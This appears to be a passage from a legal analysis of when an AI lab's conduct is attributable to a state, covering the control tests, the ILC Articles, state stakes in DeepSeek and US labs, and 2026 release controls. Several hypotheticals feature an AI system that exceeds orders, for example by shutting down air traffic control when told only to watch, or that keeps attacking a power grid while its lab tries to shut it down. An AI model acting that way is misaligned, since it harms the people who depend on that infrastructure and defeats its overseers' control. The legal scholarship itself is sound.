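The judges gave two reasons for rejecting *Nicaragua*. The first was the purpose of the attribution rules, which is to stop states from using private people for jobs that officials should not do and then disowning them. The judges did not see why this required a high degree of control in every situation. If a government hires someone to blow up a foreign power station, a court should look for specific instructions, because general authority over a person is little evidence that the government directed a particular act. In an organized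 group with a chain of command, by contrast, a member normally "conforms to the standards prevailing in the group" and obeys its head, so a state that controls the group as a whole can expect to control what its members do.

The ICTY's other reason was that courts had already been using a looser test for armed groups, but the evidence for this was weaker than it suggested. A claims commission had held Mexico responsible for a killing by a member of an irregular army auxiliary without looking for an order to kill. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal had attributed to Iran the acts of revolutionary guards who forced Americans out of their home in 1979, but the guards were doing the work of police and customs officers, which can itself be a ground for attribution. In *Loizidou v. Turkey*, the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for the authorities of northern Cyprus because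 the Turkish army had "effective overall control" there, but the ICTY judges acknowledged that this case concerned a local administration rather than an army. Only a German ruling, *Jorgić*, dealt with the Bosnian Serb forces, and the court in that case was deciding whether the war was international.

Under the overall control test, a state must not only equip and finance a group but also coordinate its military activity or help plan it in general terms before the group's acts are attributed to the state. The state need not choose targets or order the crime in question. The tribunal illustrated why money and weapons are not enough by citing several governments that gave bases or military aid to the Palestine Liberation Organization and the African National Congress. Even the states fighting those movements did not hold these governments responsible for what the movements did.

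The tribunal required different amounts of evidence in different circumstances. The evidence must be more extensive if the group operates outside the controlling state's territory, as the contras did, though the link may be easier to prove if that state is a neighbor trying to gain territory through the group. It is unclear how this would apply to a company whose machines are in B and whose software is switching off substations in A.

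### Why individuals got a stricter rule

For individuals, and for groups without a military structure, the tribunal kept a rule close to the one in *Nicaragua*. The state must have given specific instructions for the act, or publicly approved it afterwards.

The tribunal's main example was the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The ICJ had found that the students who stormed the building were not at first acting for Iran, since no Iranian authority had told them to do so. At that stage, Iran was responsible only for failing to protect the embassy. Once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, the students became agents of the state, and holding the hostages became an act of Iran.

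General encouragement did not count as instructions in *Short v. Iran*. Armed revolutionaries had ordered the claimant, an American, to leave the country, and he relied partly on Khomeini's anti-American speeches. The claims tribunal found the speeches too general because they had not called for the expulsion of Americans. A speech by B's president urging the country's companies to win the AI race would be even weaker evidence.

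The appeal judges also said an individual can be treated as part of the state without proof of instructions, based on how the person actually behaves inside the state's structure. They cited Pieter Menten, a Dutchman who wore a German uniform and served as an interpreter for a German killing squad in Poland. A Dutch court treated him as a functionary of the German forces. An engineer from L who spent a year inside B's cyber command, doing its work under its officers, might become part of the state in this sense, but the engineer's colleagues back at L would not.

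### Article 8 and the Commission's commentary

The International Law Commission finished its Articles two years after *Tadić*. Article 8 covers people who are in fact "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state. It doesn't specify how much control is needed. It also doesn't mention armed groups, so it can apply to a company as easily as to a militia.

In its commentary, the Commission treats instructions, direction and control as alternatives, so a claimant needs to prove only one. Instructions typically involve a government recruiting private people as auxiliaries without making them officials, for example by sending volunteers on a mission abroad. For direction or control, the Commission requires that the state directed or controlled the specific operation and that the conduct was an integral part of it. Acts only loosely connected with the operation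 do not count.

Whichever alternative the claimant chooses, the claimant must link it to the wrongful conduct itself. This limits A's claim in the fourth variant. If an official orders L to train a model, and L's sales staff later rent the model to a criminal gang that uses it to attack A, the order does not cover the attack.

The Commission leaned toward *Nicaragua* without fully rejecting *Tadić*. It pointed out that the tribunal in *Tadić* had been dealing with individual guilt and the rules of war, not the responsibility of states. But it also wrote that the necessary degree of control had to be assessed case by case, so supporters of either test could still argue for it.

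### Srebrenica

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. Bosnia had sued Yugoslavia, later replaced in the case by Serbia, and argued that this genocide was a Yugoslav act. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ (2007) had to choose between its own test and the tribunal's.

The Court first considered whether the killers were organs of Yugoslavia. Yugoslavia had paid the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers and handled the paperwork for promoting their commander, General Ratko Mladić. The Court held that this did not make the officers Yugoslav organs, because the president of the Bosnian Serb republic had appointed them and, as far as the evidence showed, they took their orders from that republic or its army.

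The Court then considered complete dependence, a test it said was meant to stop states from escaping responsibility by acting through bodies whose independence is "purely fictitious". It added that such cases must be exceptional. The Bosnian Serbs could not have conducted their most important operations without Yugoslav support, but they had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, which the Court took as evidence of "some qualified, but real, margin of independence". By that standard, a lab that had refused even one important government request would have useful evidence that it was not an organ of the state.

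The judgment also corrected the Yugoslavia tribunal, which had read *Nicaragua* (1986) as containing only one test for people who are not officials. The ICJ explained that complete dependence and effective control are separate tests. Complete dependence concerns the whole relationship between the state and the body, and makes the state answerable for everything the body does in that dependent role. Effective control requires no such relationship, but the claimant must prove it for each operation in which a violation occurred.

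Srebrenica shows how much attribution can depend on which operation is examined. A Dutch research institute concluded that Belgrade knew about the planned attack on the town, and reported that two Western intelligence services believed the July operations were coordinated with Belgrade. But it found no evidence that Yugoslav personnel had helped prepare the executions, and traced the decision to the Bosnian Serb general staff. Even if Belgrade had helped plan the capture of the town, that would not have made the later killings Belgrade's act. The Court did find that Serbia had breached a separate duty to prevent the genocide.

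Bosnia argued that genocide consists of many acts spread over time and place, so the Court should look at Yugoslavia's control over the whole campaign. The Court refused, holding that the rules of attribution do not change with the nature of the wrong unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule. This ruling weakens any government's argument that advanced AI is so dangerous that a looser link should be enough, since it is hard to see why the Court would relax the test for AI after refusing to do so for genocide.

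The Court rejected overall control as a rule of state responsibility for several reasons. It said that the tribunal's job was to try individuals, and that the tribunal had not needed to decide when states are responsible. It also saw no logical need to use the same test to decide whether a war is international and who is responsible for a particular crime in it. Its main reason was that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and overall control stretched the connection between the state and the wrong "almost to breaking point". The Court accepted that the test might well be suitable for classifying wars, and the International Criminal Court has since used it for that.

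### When the controlled body disobeys

Suppose B's government wants to find weaknesses in A's power grid but strictly forbids anyone to damage it. The search goes wrong and the grid fails. Whether the blackout is B's act depends on who carried out the search.

If it was B's cyber command, the orders do not relieve B of responsibility. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its organs, and for bodies it has empowered to exercise governmental authority, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they were acting in an official capacity. In the *Youmans* case of 1926, a Mexican official sent soldiers to protect Americans from a mob, and the soldiers joined the mob. The claims commission held Mexico responsible, observing that soldiers who loot or injure people are always breaking some rule set by their superiors. If disobedience were a defense, a state would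 hardly ever be responsible for its army. The same rule would apply to a completely dependent company, since the law treats it as an organ.

Article 8 contains no such provision. According to the Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to private people does not generally assume the risk that those instructions will be carried out unlawfully. In doubtful cases, the test is whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If L was doing the search on B's instructions, a blackout caused by the probing itself looks incidental. If L's software had emptied a bank in a third country, that would have gone well beyond the mission.

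The tribunal was stricter with states in *Tadić*. It imagined a government that hires a private detective to guard a foreign diplomat, whom the detective then mistreats. The judges thought the state should be responsible for the abuse, much as it would be for an official's, because it had asked the detective to act on its behalf. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view, at least where the abuse has little to do with the guard work.

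The result is different again if the state had effective control of the operation. In the Commission's view, the state then remains responsible even when someone ignored a particular instruction. So if B's officers were supervising L's search hour by hour, B could not avoid responsibility by producing a memo that prohibited damage.

All these rules were written with disobedient people in mind. When a missile veers off course, we treat that as a failure of the operation rather than as the missile exceeding its instructions, and the launch is still the act of the state that launched it. Treating an AI system as equipment seems the better fit for most cases today, and it would make B answerable for a malfunction in an operation that B controlled. It does not help A in the fifth variant, where B was running no operation.

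### Is effective control too strict?

The best-known critic of the ICJ's position was Antonio Cassese, an Italian law professor who had been one of the appeal judges in *Tadić* and was therefore defending his own work. In *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, Cassese (2007) complained that the Court had never shown where the effective control test came from, and that this gave its reasoning "a tinge of oracularity". The Court cited no state practice for the test in 1986. The International Law Commission then relied on the 1986 judgment, and in 2007 the Court relied on both the Commission and its own earlier judgment.

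He also argued that the test encourages governments to evade responsibility. A government that wants a foreign target destroyed can arm a group, help it plan and take care never to mention the crimes that everyone expects it to commit. Cassese thought Article 7 expressed a general principle that whoever uses others to do harm is responsible for what those others do, even when they exceed their authority. The Spanish government once defended that rule on the ground that there would usually be "no practical way of proving" whether an agent had acted on orders. Cassese accepted effective control for individuals acting alone and objected only to its use for organized armed groups.

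Awn Al-Khasawneh, the Court's vice-president, dissented in 2007 on related grounds. According to the summary of his opinion in *Bosnian genocide case*, he thought the effective control test was unsuitable for international crimes that a state and a group commit with a common purpose, and preferred overall control for them. That argument would apply to an AI company only if it and its government shared a criminal aim, not just a wish to build better models.

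The dispute is partly about what *Tadić* decided. The ICTY's own digest, *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic*, gives some support to the Court's narrow reading. It presents overall control as a test for applying Article 2 of the tribunal's statute, which covers crimes in international wars. But Cassese was right that the judgment itself went further. Rightly or wrongly, the judges expressly relied on the law of state responsibility because they found no suitable rule in the law of war.

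Cassese's argument about practice is less convincing. The Court should have shown its evidence, but so should anyone proposing an alternative, and the cases the tribunal collected do not establish a general rule that states answer for every act of the armed groups they help to direct. Under the Court's approach, a state still cannot avoid responsibility by using a sham organization, because the state answers for the acts of a group that depends on it completely. Cassese worries more about a group that makes its own decisions while a state equips it and helps to plan its violence. The Court would hold that state responsible for its own help and for any operation it controlled, but not for the group's other acts.

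Mohamed Shahabuddeen, another judge on the *Tadić* appeal, took a middle position relevant to self-defense. He distinguished whether Yugoslavia was using force through the Bosnian Serb army from whether it was responsible for that army's war crimes. He thought the ICJ had applied effective control more flexibly in *Nicaragua* when the issue was force. Cassese replied that the Court in *Nicaragua* had held the United States responsible only for what American officials did in arming and training the contras. He added that it would be absurd to have an easier test for breaches of the most important prohibition in international law.

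The purpose of the finding also matters. A strict test may leave a victim who seeks compensation with nothing, even though a state helped cause the harm. But when a state claims self-defense, a loose test may expose another country to bombing over an operation its government did not choose. Someone could reasonably find Cassese persuasive about compensation and still want the stricter test before a state uses force.

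For now, a government planning a strike would be unwise to rely on the overall control test, because the International Court of Justice, the main court for disputes between states, rejected it in 2007. The Court would probably never hear a case between the United States and China, since neither accepts its general jurisdiction, but their lawyers would still have to address that judgment in the Security Council.

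### Is a company like an armed group?

If the tribunal was right, A would want to argue that L is an organized group and that overall control is therefore enough. L does have a structure, with a board, a chief executive, departments and written policies. Its employees generally do what their managers tell them, probably more reliably than the contras followed orders.

The wording of *Tadić* supports both sides. At one point the ICTY contrasted individuals with "an organised and hierarchically structured group", and gave military units and armed bands as examples. A company could fit that description. But when the tribunal summed up its rule, it required specific instructions for any group that is "not militarily organised", which would subject almost every company to the stricter rule. None of the cases it relied on for the looser rule attributed a company's conduct to a state.

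The reasons behind the rule favor the second reading. In a hierarchy, control at the top is likely to reach the people below, and this is as true of L as of an army. But overall control also requires the state to help plan the group's military activity. A government that helps a militia plan a campaign knows it is planning violence, so it is fair to hold it responsible for violence it did not order in detail. Helping L plan next year's research does not involve B in planning violence, so if L's system later wrecks A's grid, B's part in the research plan is very weak evidence of who was behind the damage.

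Part of a company might be different. Suppose B's cyber command pays for a team inside L, gives it computers and agrees with its head every few months on the kinds of foreign networks the team should try to disable. The team picks its own targets. One night it takes down A's air traffic control system, and planes crash. The overall control test would probably be met, because the team has a chain of command and carries out attacks, and B finances the team and helps plan its attacks in general terms. The effective control test would not be met unless A could show that B's officers had directed or controlled that night's operation. Complete dependence would be hard to prove for L as a whole if the rest of the company sold software to banks.

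The tests would differ most if the team's system had acted alone, for example if the team had ordered it only to watch the network and it shut the network down anyway. Under the overall control test, the state is responsible for what the group does even against instructions, so A could reasonably argue that the crashes were B's act, provided that the system's actions count as the group's. Under the effective control test, B could reply that it was not controlling any operation against air traffic control that night, and the ICJ would probably agree.

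### The tests side by side

| Test | What the state must have done | What becomes the state's act | If the body goes beyond its orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dependence (ICJ) | Kept the body wholly dependent and used that power to control it in all fields, so that its independence is a fiction | Everything the body does in that capacity | The state still answers, as it does for its own organs |
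| Instructions (Article 8) | Told the person or group to carry out the particular act | The act ordered | The state answers if the excess was incidental to the mission, but not if it clearly went beyond it |
| Effective control (ICJ, under Article 8) | Directed or controlled the particular operation in which the wrong occurred | Conduct that was an integral part of that operation | The state still answers if it controlled the operation |
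| Overall control (ICTY; the ICJ rejects it for state responsibility) | Financed and equipped a militarily organized group, and helped to coordinate or plan its military activity in general | What the group and its members do in the course of that activity | The state still answers |

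## Does state ownership or funding make a lab part of the state?

If B's treasury bought every share in L, the purchase alone would change very little under the law of state responsibility. A would still have to show that L had become an organ of B, that B's law had given L public powers, or that B had used its shares to make L do what A was complaining about.

### What makes something an organ

Article 4 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) attributes to a state everything its organs do in their official role, without requiring proof that they acted on orders. Organs include courts, legislatures, junior officials, and provincial and city governments. In 1999, when a German national faced execution in Arizona, the International Court of Justice told the United States to take all measures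 at its disposal to prevent it, although the decision lay with Arizona's governor. An official order to a lab from a Chinese mayor or an American governor would therefore be attributable to China or the United States, just like an order from the national government.

A state organ's business dealings are also acts of the state. If B's defense ministry trained a chatbot on its own computers and sold it to banks, both the training and the sales would be acts of B.

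Lawyers look first at a state's own law to see which bodies are its organs. But as the International Law Commission explained, if a body in fact acts as an organ, the state cannot avoid responsibility for it by denying it that status. The Court's test of complete dependence serves a similar purpose, though it is very hard to meet.

### When the law gives a company public powers

Article 5 covers bodies that are outside the state but exercise some of its authority. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers. An arrest by its guards is an act of the state, but its ticket sales and carriage purchases are not. The same rule applies to a security firm that guards prisoners and an airline that carries out immigration checks.

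Article 5 could easily apply to an AI company. If B's parliament authorized L to decide visa applications, and L's model wrongly rejected thousands of people from A, the rejections would be B's acts. A would not have to prove that B controlled the decisions, since Article 5 applies even when the company uses its own judgment. But L's next training run would still be private conduct.

For Article 5 to apply, the Commission requires a law that specifically authorizes the conduct as an exercise of public authority, a category it calls "narrow". A license that merely permits an activity as part of general regulation isn't enough. In the first variant, B permits L to train large models much as it permits airlines to fly, so Article 5 does not apply.

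But it did not define governmental authority, and it accepted that what counts as governmental depends partly on a society's history and traditions. It also considered what the powers are, how and why the law grants them, and how far the body must account to the government for using them. A might argue that building very advanced AI is a governmental function, especially if B had passed a law naming L as its national AI developer. That argument would be hard to make, because private companies have long built warships and fighter jets without anyone treating their factories as part of the government.

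Breaking into foreign networks on a country's behalf is much closer to what only governments do. If B passed a law authorizing L to carry out such operations, A could attribute L's intrusions to B under Article 5 without showing that an official directed each one. Such a law would help A's case more than proof that B owns shares in L.

### Why lawyers presume that a state-owned company is separate

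International law generally treats a company as legally distinct from its shareholders. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice refused to let Belgium claim for Belgian shareholders when the injured company was Canadian. The Commission applied the same separation to state-owned companies. It presumed that their conduct is not the state's, even if the state set them up, unless the company form is a mere device for fraud or evasion. If B moved its hackers into a new company and changed nothing else, A could ask a court to ignore the company's separate status.

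The Commission drew most of its examples from the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which began work in 1981, after the Iranian revolution. Iran's new government owned or had taken over much of the economy, so American businesses often had complaints against state-owned companies. In *SEDCO*, the state-owned National Iranian Oil Company had in effect seized an American firm's property. The tribunal declined to attribute the seizure to Iran on the basis of ownership because no one had proved that Iran had used its ownership to direct the company to take the property.

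Conduct was attributed to the state, however, in *Foremost*, which involved dividends that an Iranian dairy company had withheld from American investors, and in *American Bell*. The Commission cites both as cases in which the state used its ownership or control specifically to achieve a particular result. It cites *Phillips*, another dispute involving the National Iranian Oil Company, as a case in which the company was exercising public powers. Iran owned the oil company throughout, yet the company's conduct was attributed to Iran in *Phillips* and not in *SEDCO*. A court would likewise have to examine each of L's acts separately.

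Other areas of law more readily treat state-owned companies as part of the state. In *Maffezini v. Spain* (2000), an Argentine investor had a dispute with Sodiga, a development company in the Spanish region of Galicia. The investment tribunal presumed that a company the state owns or controls is a state entity and left Spain to prove otherwise, which is roughly the reverse of the Commission's approach. In *Hertzberg v. Finland* (1982), the UN Human Rights Committee held Finland responsible for its national broadcaster's actions, citing the state's 90 percent stake in the company and its specific control over it.

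A could cite these decisions, but they would not help it much. The tribunal in *Maffezini* started with a presumption against the state, but at that stage it was deciding only whether it could hear the claim. When it reached the merits, it looked at what Sodiga had been doing and separated its public functions from its commercial ones. It held Spain responsible for a transfer that Sodiga had made from the investor's bank account without his consent, but not for the poor business advice he said Sodiga had given him.

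### What a state answers for when it pays

A government can also support a lab without owning any, through grants, cheap loans, tax credits or free electricity. International courts agree more about funding than about control. The International Court of Justice held that US financing of the contras did not make their acts attributable to the United States, and even the Yugoslavia tribunal's looser test requires more than financing and equipping a group.

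The payment is still the government's own act, and it may be unlawful. In *Nicaragua*, the Court held that the United States had used force against Nicaragua by arming and training the contras, but that merely funding them was an unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs, not a use of force.

Suppose B gives L a billion dollars toward a training run. The funding isn't even intervention, because L is building a product, while the contras were trying to coerce a foreign government. If L had been attacking A's networks for months and B kept paying for the attacks, the comparison with the contras would be fair, and B's payments would probably be unlawful. The payments still would not be a use of force, so they could not be an armed attack.

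A might argue that computing power is more like a weapon than like money. That argument would strengthen A's complaint but would not give it a right of self-defense. B may have given L time on a state supercomputer, or thousands of chips that L could not have bought elsewhere. If L was using this computing power to attack A, supplying it looks rather like arming the contras, but the Court did not treat arming rebels as an armed attack either.

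### DeepSeek's smallest important shareholder

DeepSeek is a useful test because the Chinese state now owns some of it. *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) says Liang Wenfeng launched the company in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. DeepSeek took its first outside investment in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in May that this money had come from the Chinese government, through a fund that finances the country's biggest chipmakers and was leading the funding round.

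The reports a month later were quite different. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* relayed an account that Reuters could not immediately verify, from the news site The Information. According to that account, DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), but investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They received no votes and could not sell for five years. The only exception was another state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund.

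That fund bought its shares directly and is free to vote or sell them. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round* reports that it paid 1 billion yuan, which Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* gives as about $150 million. The research firm Sacra calculates from a July filing that DeepSeek was worth about 351 billion yuan, which would make the fund's stake about 0.3 percent. Norway's oil fund has long held a larger percentage of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and nobody attributes Google's models to Norway.

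The special terms matter more than the size of the stake. Tencent, the largest outside investor, was putting in around ten times as much but was refused the same rights, so the company presumably had a reason to please the smaller shareholder. Small stakes in Chinese technology companies can also carry unusual powers. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its directors.

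Still, none of the reports on DeepSeek describes the fund using its votes to make the company do anything. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) presents the June deal as strengthening Liang's hold on the company. On those facts, A could not rely on *Foremost* or *American Bell*, because it could not name a result that the state had used its shares to achieve.

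DeepSeek raised money again in October, this time nearly $16 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. If they received votes too, the state may now have more influence than the June figures suggest. A would need to know what those votes allow the state to do, and whether the state has done it.

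### Washington considers buying in

The American government owns shares in many companies, but as of early December 2026 it was not publicly known to have acquired a stake in a leading AI lab. On June 5, President Trump said that it might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the administration already held interests in roughly 20 private companies. They include chipmakers and mining firms. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) notes that the government often got its shares in return for federal money that had originally come without that condition.

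The most specific plan came from OpenAI, which discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the conversations in July as very preliminary. The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same proportion to a public fund modeled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

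A fund that only collects dividends would give a foreign government little basis for attributing a lab's work to the state, but the details of the fund would matter. Mueller (2026), in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares to seed Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Under Bessent's plan, the shareholders might be millions of American children rather than the government. Lutnick's fund could leave the government with the voting rights.

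Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would go much further, requiring the biggest AI firms to hand over half their stock to a public fund, with voting rights and seats on their boards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way. Sacks was warning about domestic politics, but China's lawyers could quote the remark to argue that American labs belong to the American state. The remark would not be enough for attribution, because even with half the shares, Washington would have to use its position to bring about the particular conduct that China complained of.

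Axios points out that a stake would give the government a financial interest when it decides whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. That interest might explain why an official let a risky model through, but it would not show that the government ordered anyone to misuse the model.

### Labs that belong to a sovereign fund

State ownership is much heavier at Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched in May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the country's prime minister and the fund's chairman, also became chairman of Humain. The company builds data centers and Arabic-language models but is not a frontier lab.

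Even here, Humain is presumed to be separate from the state. If the fund is a state organ, its decision to create Humain was an act of Saudi Arabia, as is every vote it casts as a shareholder, but what Humain's engineers do afterwards is not automatically attributable to Saudi Arabia.

It matters more that Humain's chairman is also the crown prince. A state is responsible for its officials' acts even when they exceed their authority, as Mexico was in *Youmans*, provided they appear to be acting officially. If the crown prince told Humain to break into a neighbor's power grid, Saudi Arabia could hardly argue that he was speaking only as a company chairman, though the neighbor would need evidence that he gave the instruction.

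An ownership rule would work badly because sovereign funds also invest abroad. MGX, a fund linked to Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, backed OpenAI's last funding round, according to the newsletter AI Fire. If owning shares were enough for attribution, a government that feared OpenAI's models could attribute the company's work to the United Arab Emirates. The Commission accepts that the same conduct can be attributable to several states at once, so an attacking government could target whichever shareholder state was least able to retaliate.

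### The second variant

In the second variant, B's treasury owns a tenth of L, votes its shares and can be outvoted. The treasury votes as an organ of B, so its vote is B's act, but L's work is not. L's work still wouldn't be B's act if the treasury bought another tenth, or half the company, and left the managers to run it.

The answer could change if the treasury used its stake to achieve a particular result. For example, L's board might be split over whether to break into A's power company, and the treasury's votes might decide in favor. Or the treasury might privately warn the founder that it will sell its shares and ruin L's stock market listing unless L goes ahead. In either case, A would have a good argument for attributing the break-in to B under Article 8. The rest of L's work would still not be attributable to B. If the treasury had instead used its votes to get a training run approved,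 A could perhaps attribute the training run to B, but the run would not be an attack.

B's shares might also come with special powers. U.S. Steel gave the American government a "golden share" to win approval for its merger with a Japanese company. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that this share lets the government veto the closure of production facilities and some other business decisions, and that it was unclear whether officials would want something similar from AI companies. A veto mostly lets a government block a company's actions. As long as B doesn't use its veto, it has no more than the kind of potential control that the United States had over the contras.

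But a veto over closures could matter in the fifth variant, where L's system has got into A's power grid and L is trying to shut it down. If the only way to stop the system is to turn off the data center, B might use its golden share to forbid this because it likes what the system is doing to A. B would then have decided that the intrusion should continue, even though it did not start it. That resembles Iran's position after Khomeini endorsed the seizure of the American embassy. A would have a strong case that B had adopted the intrusion as its own from the time of the veto, whatever the size of B's shareholding.

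### Does separateness mean anything under a ruling party?

A critic might object that focusing on ownership underestimates the Chinese state's power over private companies. The Communist Party has committees inside large private companies, and officials can end a founder's career even if the state owns no shares. China's 2017 intelligence law requires every organization to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), the law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that ownership is a poor guide to the state's power over large Chinese firms, since private ones also depend on official favor and carry out official policy. On this view, A's lawyers cannot judge the state's power over DeepSeek from its shareholder register.

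This argument is partly right, and that part helps A. China could not escape responsibility by saying that an order to DeepSeek came from a party secretary and not a minister. The party directs the government, and under the Commission's reading of Article 4, a body that in fact acts as a state organ counts as one, whatever it is called. The order would not need to be formal either. The Commission notes that even "administrative guidance" to private businesses, the informal advice Japanese ministries were once known for, can be attributed to the state, though only the guidance itself.

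The argument wrongly treats the party's ability to give an order as proof that it gave one. The Court rejected that inference in *Nicaragua*. Most governments can force companies to act in an emergency, so if the power to direct a company were enough, American labs' work would also be attributable to the United States. American law allows the president to make private firms put defense orders ahead of their other customers. By mid-June 2026 the Commerce Department had also imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, which it lifted on July 1.

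A 2011 World Trade Organization case suggests a more careful approach. The United States had put extra duties on Chinese goods, partly because state-owned companies and banks had supplied the manufacturers with cheap materials and loans. Under the trade rules, this support was a subsidy if it came from a "public body". The WTO's Appellate Body held that majority state ownership did not make a supplier a public body, because the supplier had to possess or exercise governmental authority. But it accepted the American finding that the banks were public bodies. Chinese law required them to lend with the state's industrial policies in mind, and there was evidence that the government appointed their chief executives and that the Communist Party influenced the choice.

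Trade law has its own definitions, so A could not simply copy that result, but it could look for similar evidence. DeepSeek does not look much like those banks, since its founder still controls it and nobody has reported that the party chose him. A lab would be much more like them if the party had appointed its managers and a law required it to pursue the state's military aims. A could then start to build a case under Article 5.

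The best-known examples of the party's power over companies also show that companies make their own decisions. In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticized China's financial regulators, and within two weeks the authorities had halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group. If the company had already been acting under the government's direction, the government would have had no need to punish it. Other founders have presumably been more careful since then, and may do what they think officials want without being told. But A would have to show that a company was following the government's instructions, and acting on a guess about what the government wants doesn't meet that requirement.

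## Do governments control AI labs closely enough?

A government that owns no shares in a lab can still regulate it, delay its products, buy from it, threaten it or give it orders. Each of these powers affects a different part of the lab's work. Under the effective control test, country A has to show that country B's government controlled the specific act A complains of. If A fears a training run, proving that B's officials chose the customers for last year's model does little to show that they control the training run.

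Rules for a whole industry create the weakest connection between a state and an AI lab. A law that makes every AI developer test its models and report accidents affects how company L works, but L still decides what to build. Cases are harder to judge when officials deal with one lab about one model, as happened several times in 2026.

### What Washington can do to a release

At first, the American government saw new models early only because the labs agreed to show them. The standards agency NIST had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026, other big technology companies agreed to share models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that officials were not blocking releases at that point.

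On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and can choose the partners together with officials. Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or permit. Just Security, an American law site, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute.

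Ten days later the Commerce Department did invoke a statute. Under export control law, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter was binding, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it novel for Commerce to treat model access as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Commerce had fairly often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department exempted some partners on June 26 and lifted the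 controls on June 30.

The administration only asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), published on June 25. The next day, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Fortune (2026) reported that the company wrote that it did not want this to become the "long-term default". No law required OpenAI to agree, though it knew what had just happened to Anthropic.

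In July CNBC reported that officials running a new program, Gold Eagle, would decide which organizations could use the labs' newest models first. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) treated this as a transfer of power from the labs to the government. Quartz (2026) reported that a White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This denial is hard to reconcile with a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Each statement may be accurate about a different model, since Commerce had required a license for Fable 5 but never for GPT-5.6.

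The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August, an official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The companies at a White House meeting that week agreed to it, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described it as a de facto licensing system.

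Conner had already made that case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. His evidence included the export controls, the limits on GPT-5.6, and a report that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" on July 8 for a broad launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of American politics, had reached much the same conclusion in June. At the end of September, six companies signed further promises about audits and internal controls. Duball presents these as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

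Chinese release rules have a clearer legal status. Under the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service able to shape opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The service's answers must also uphold "core socialist values", a requirement that regulates the product more closely than anything in the American order. But Article 2 exempts organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese lab can therefore train a model for its own research without registering it under these rules.

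### Is a power to block a release a power over the work?

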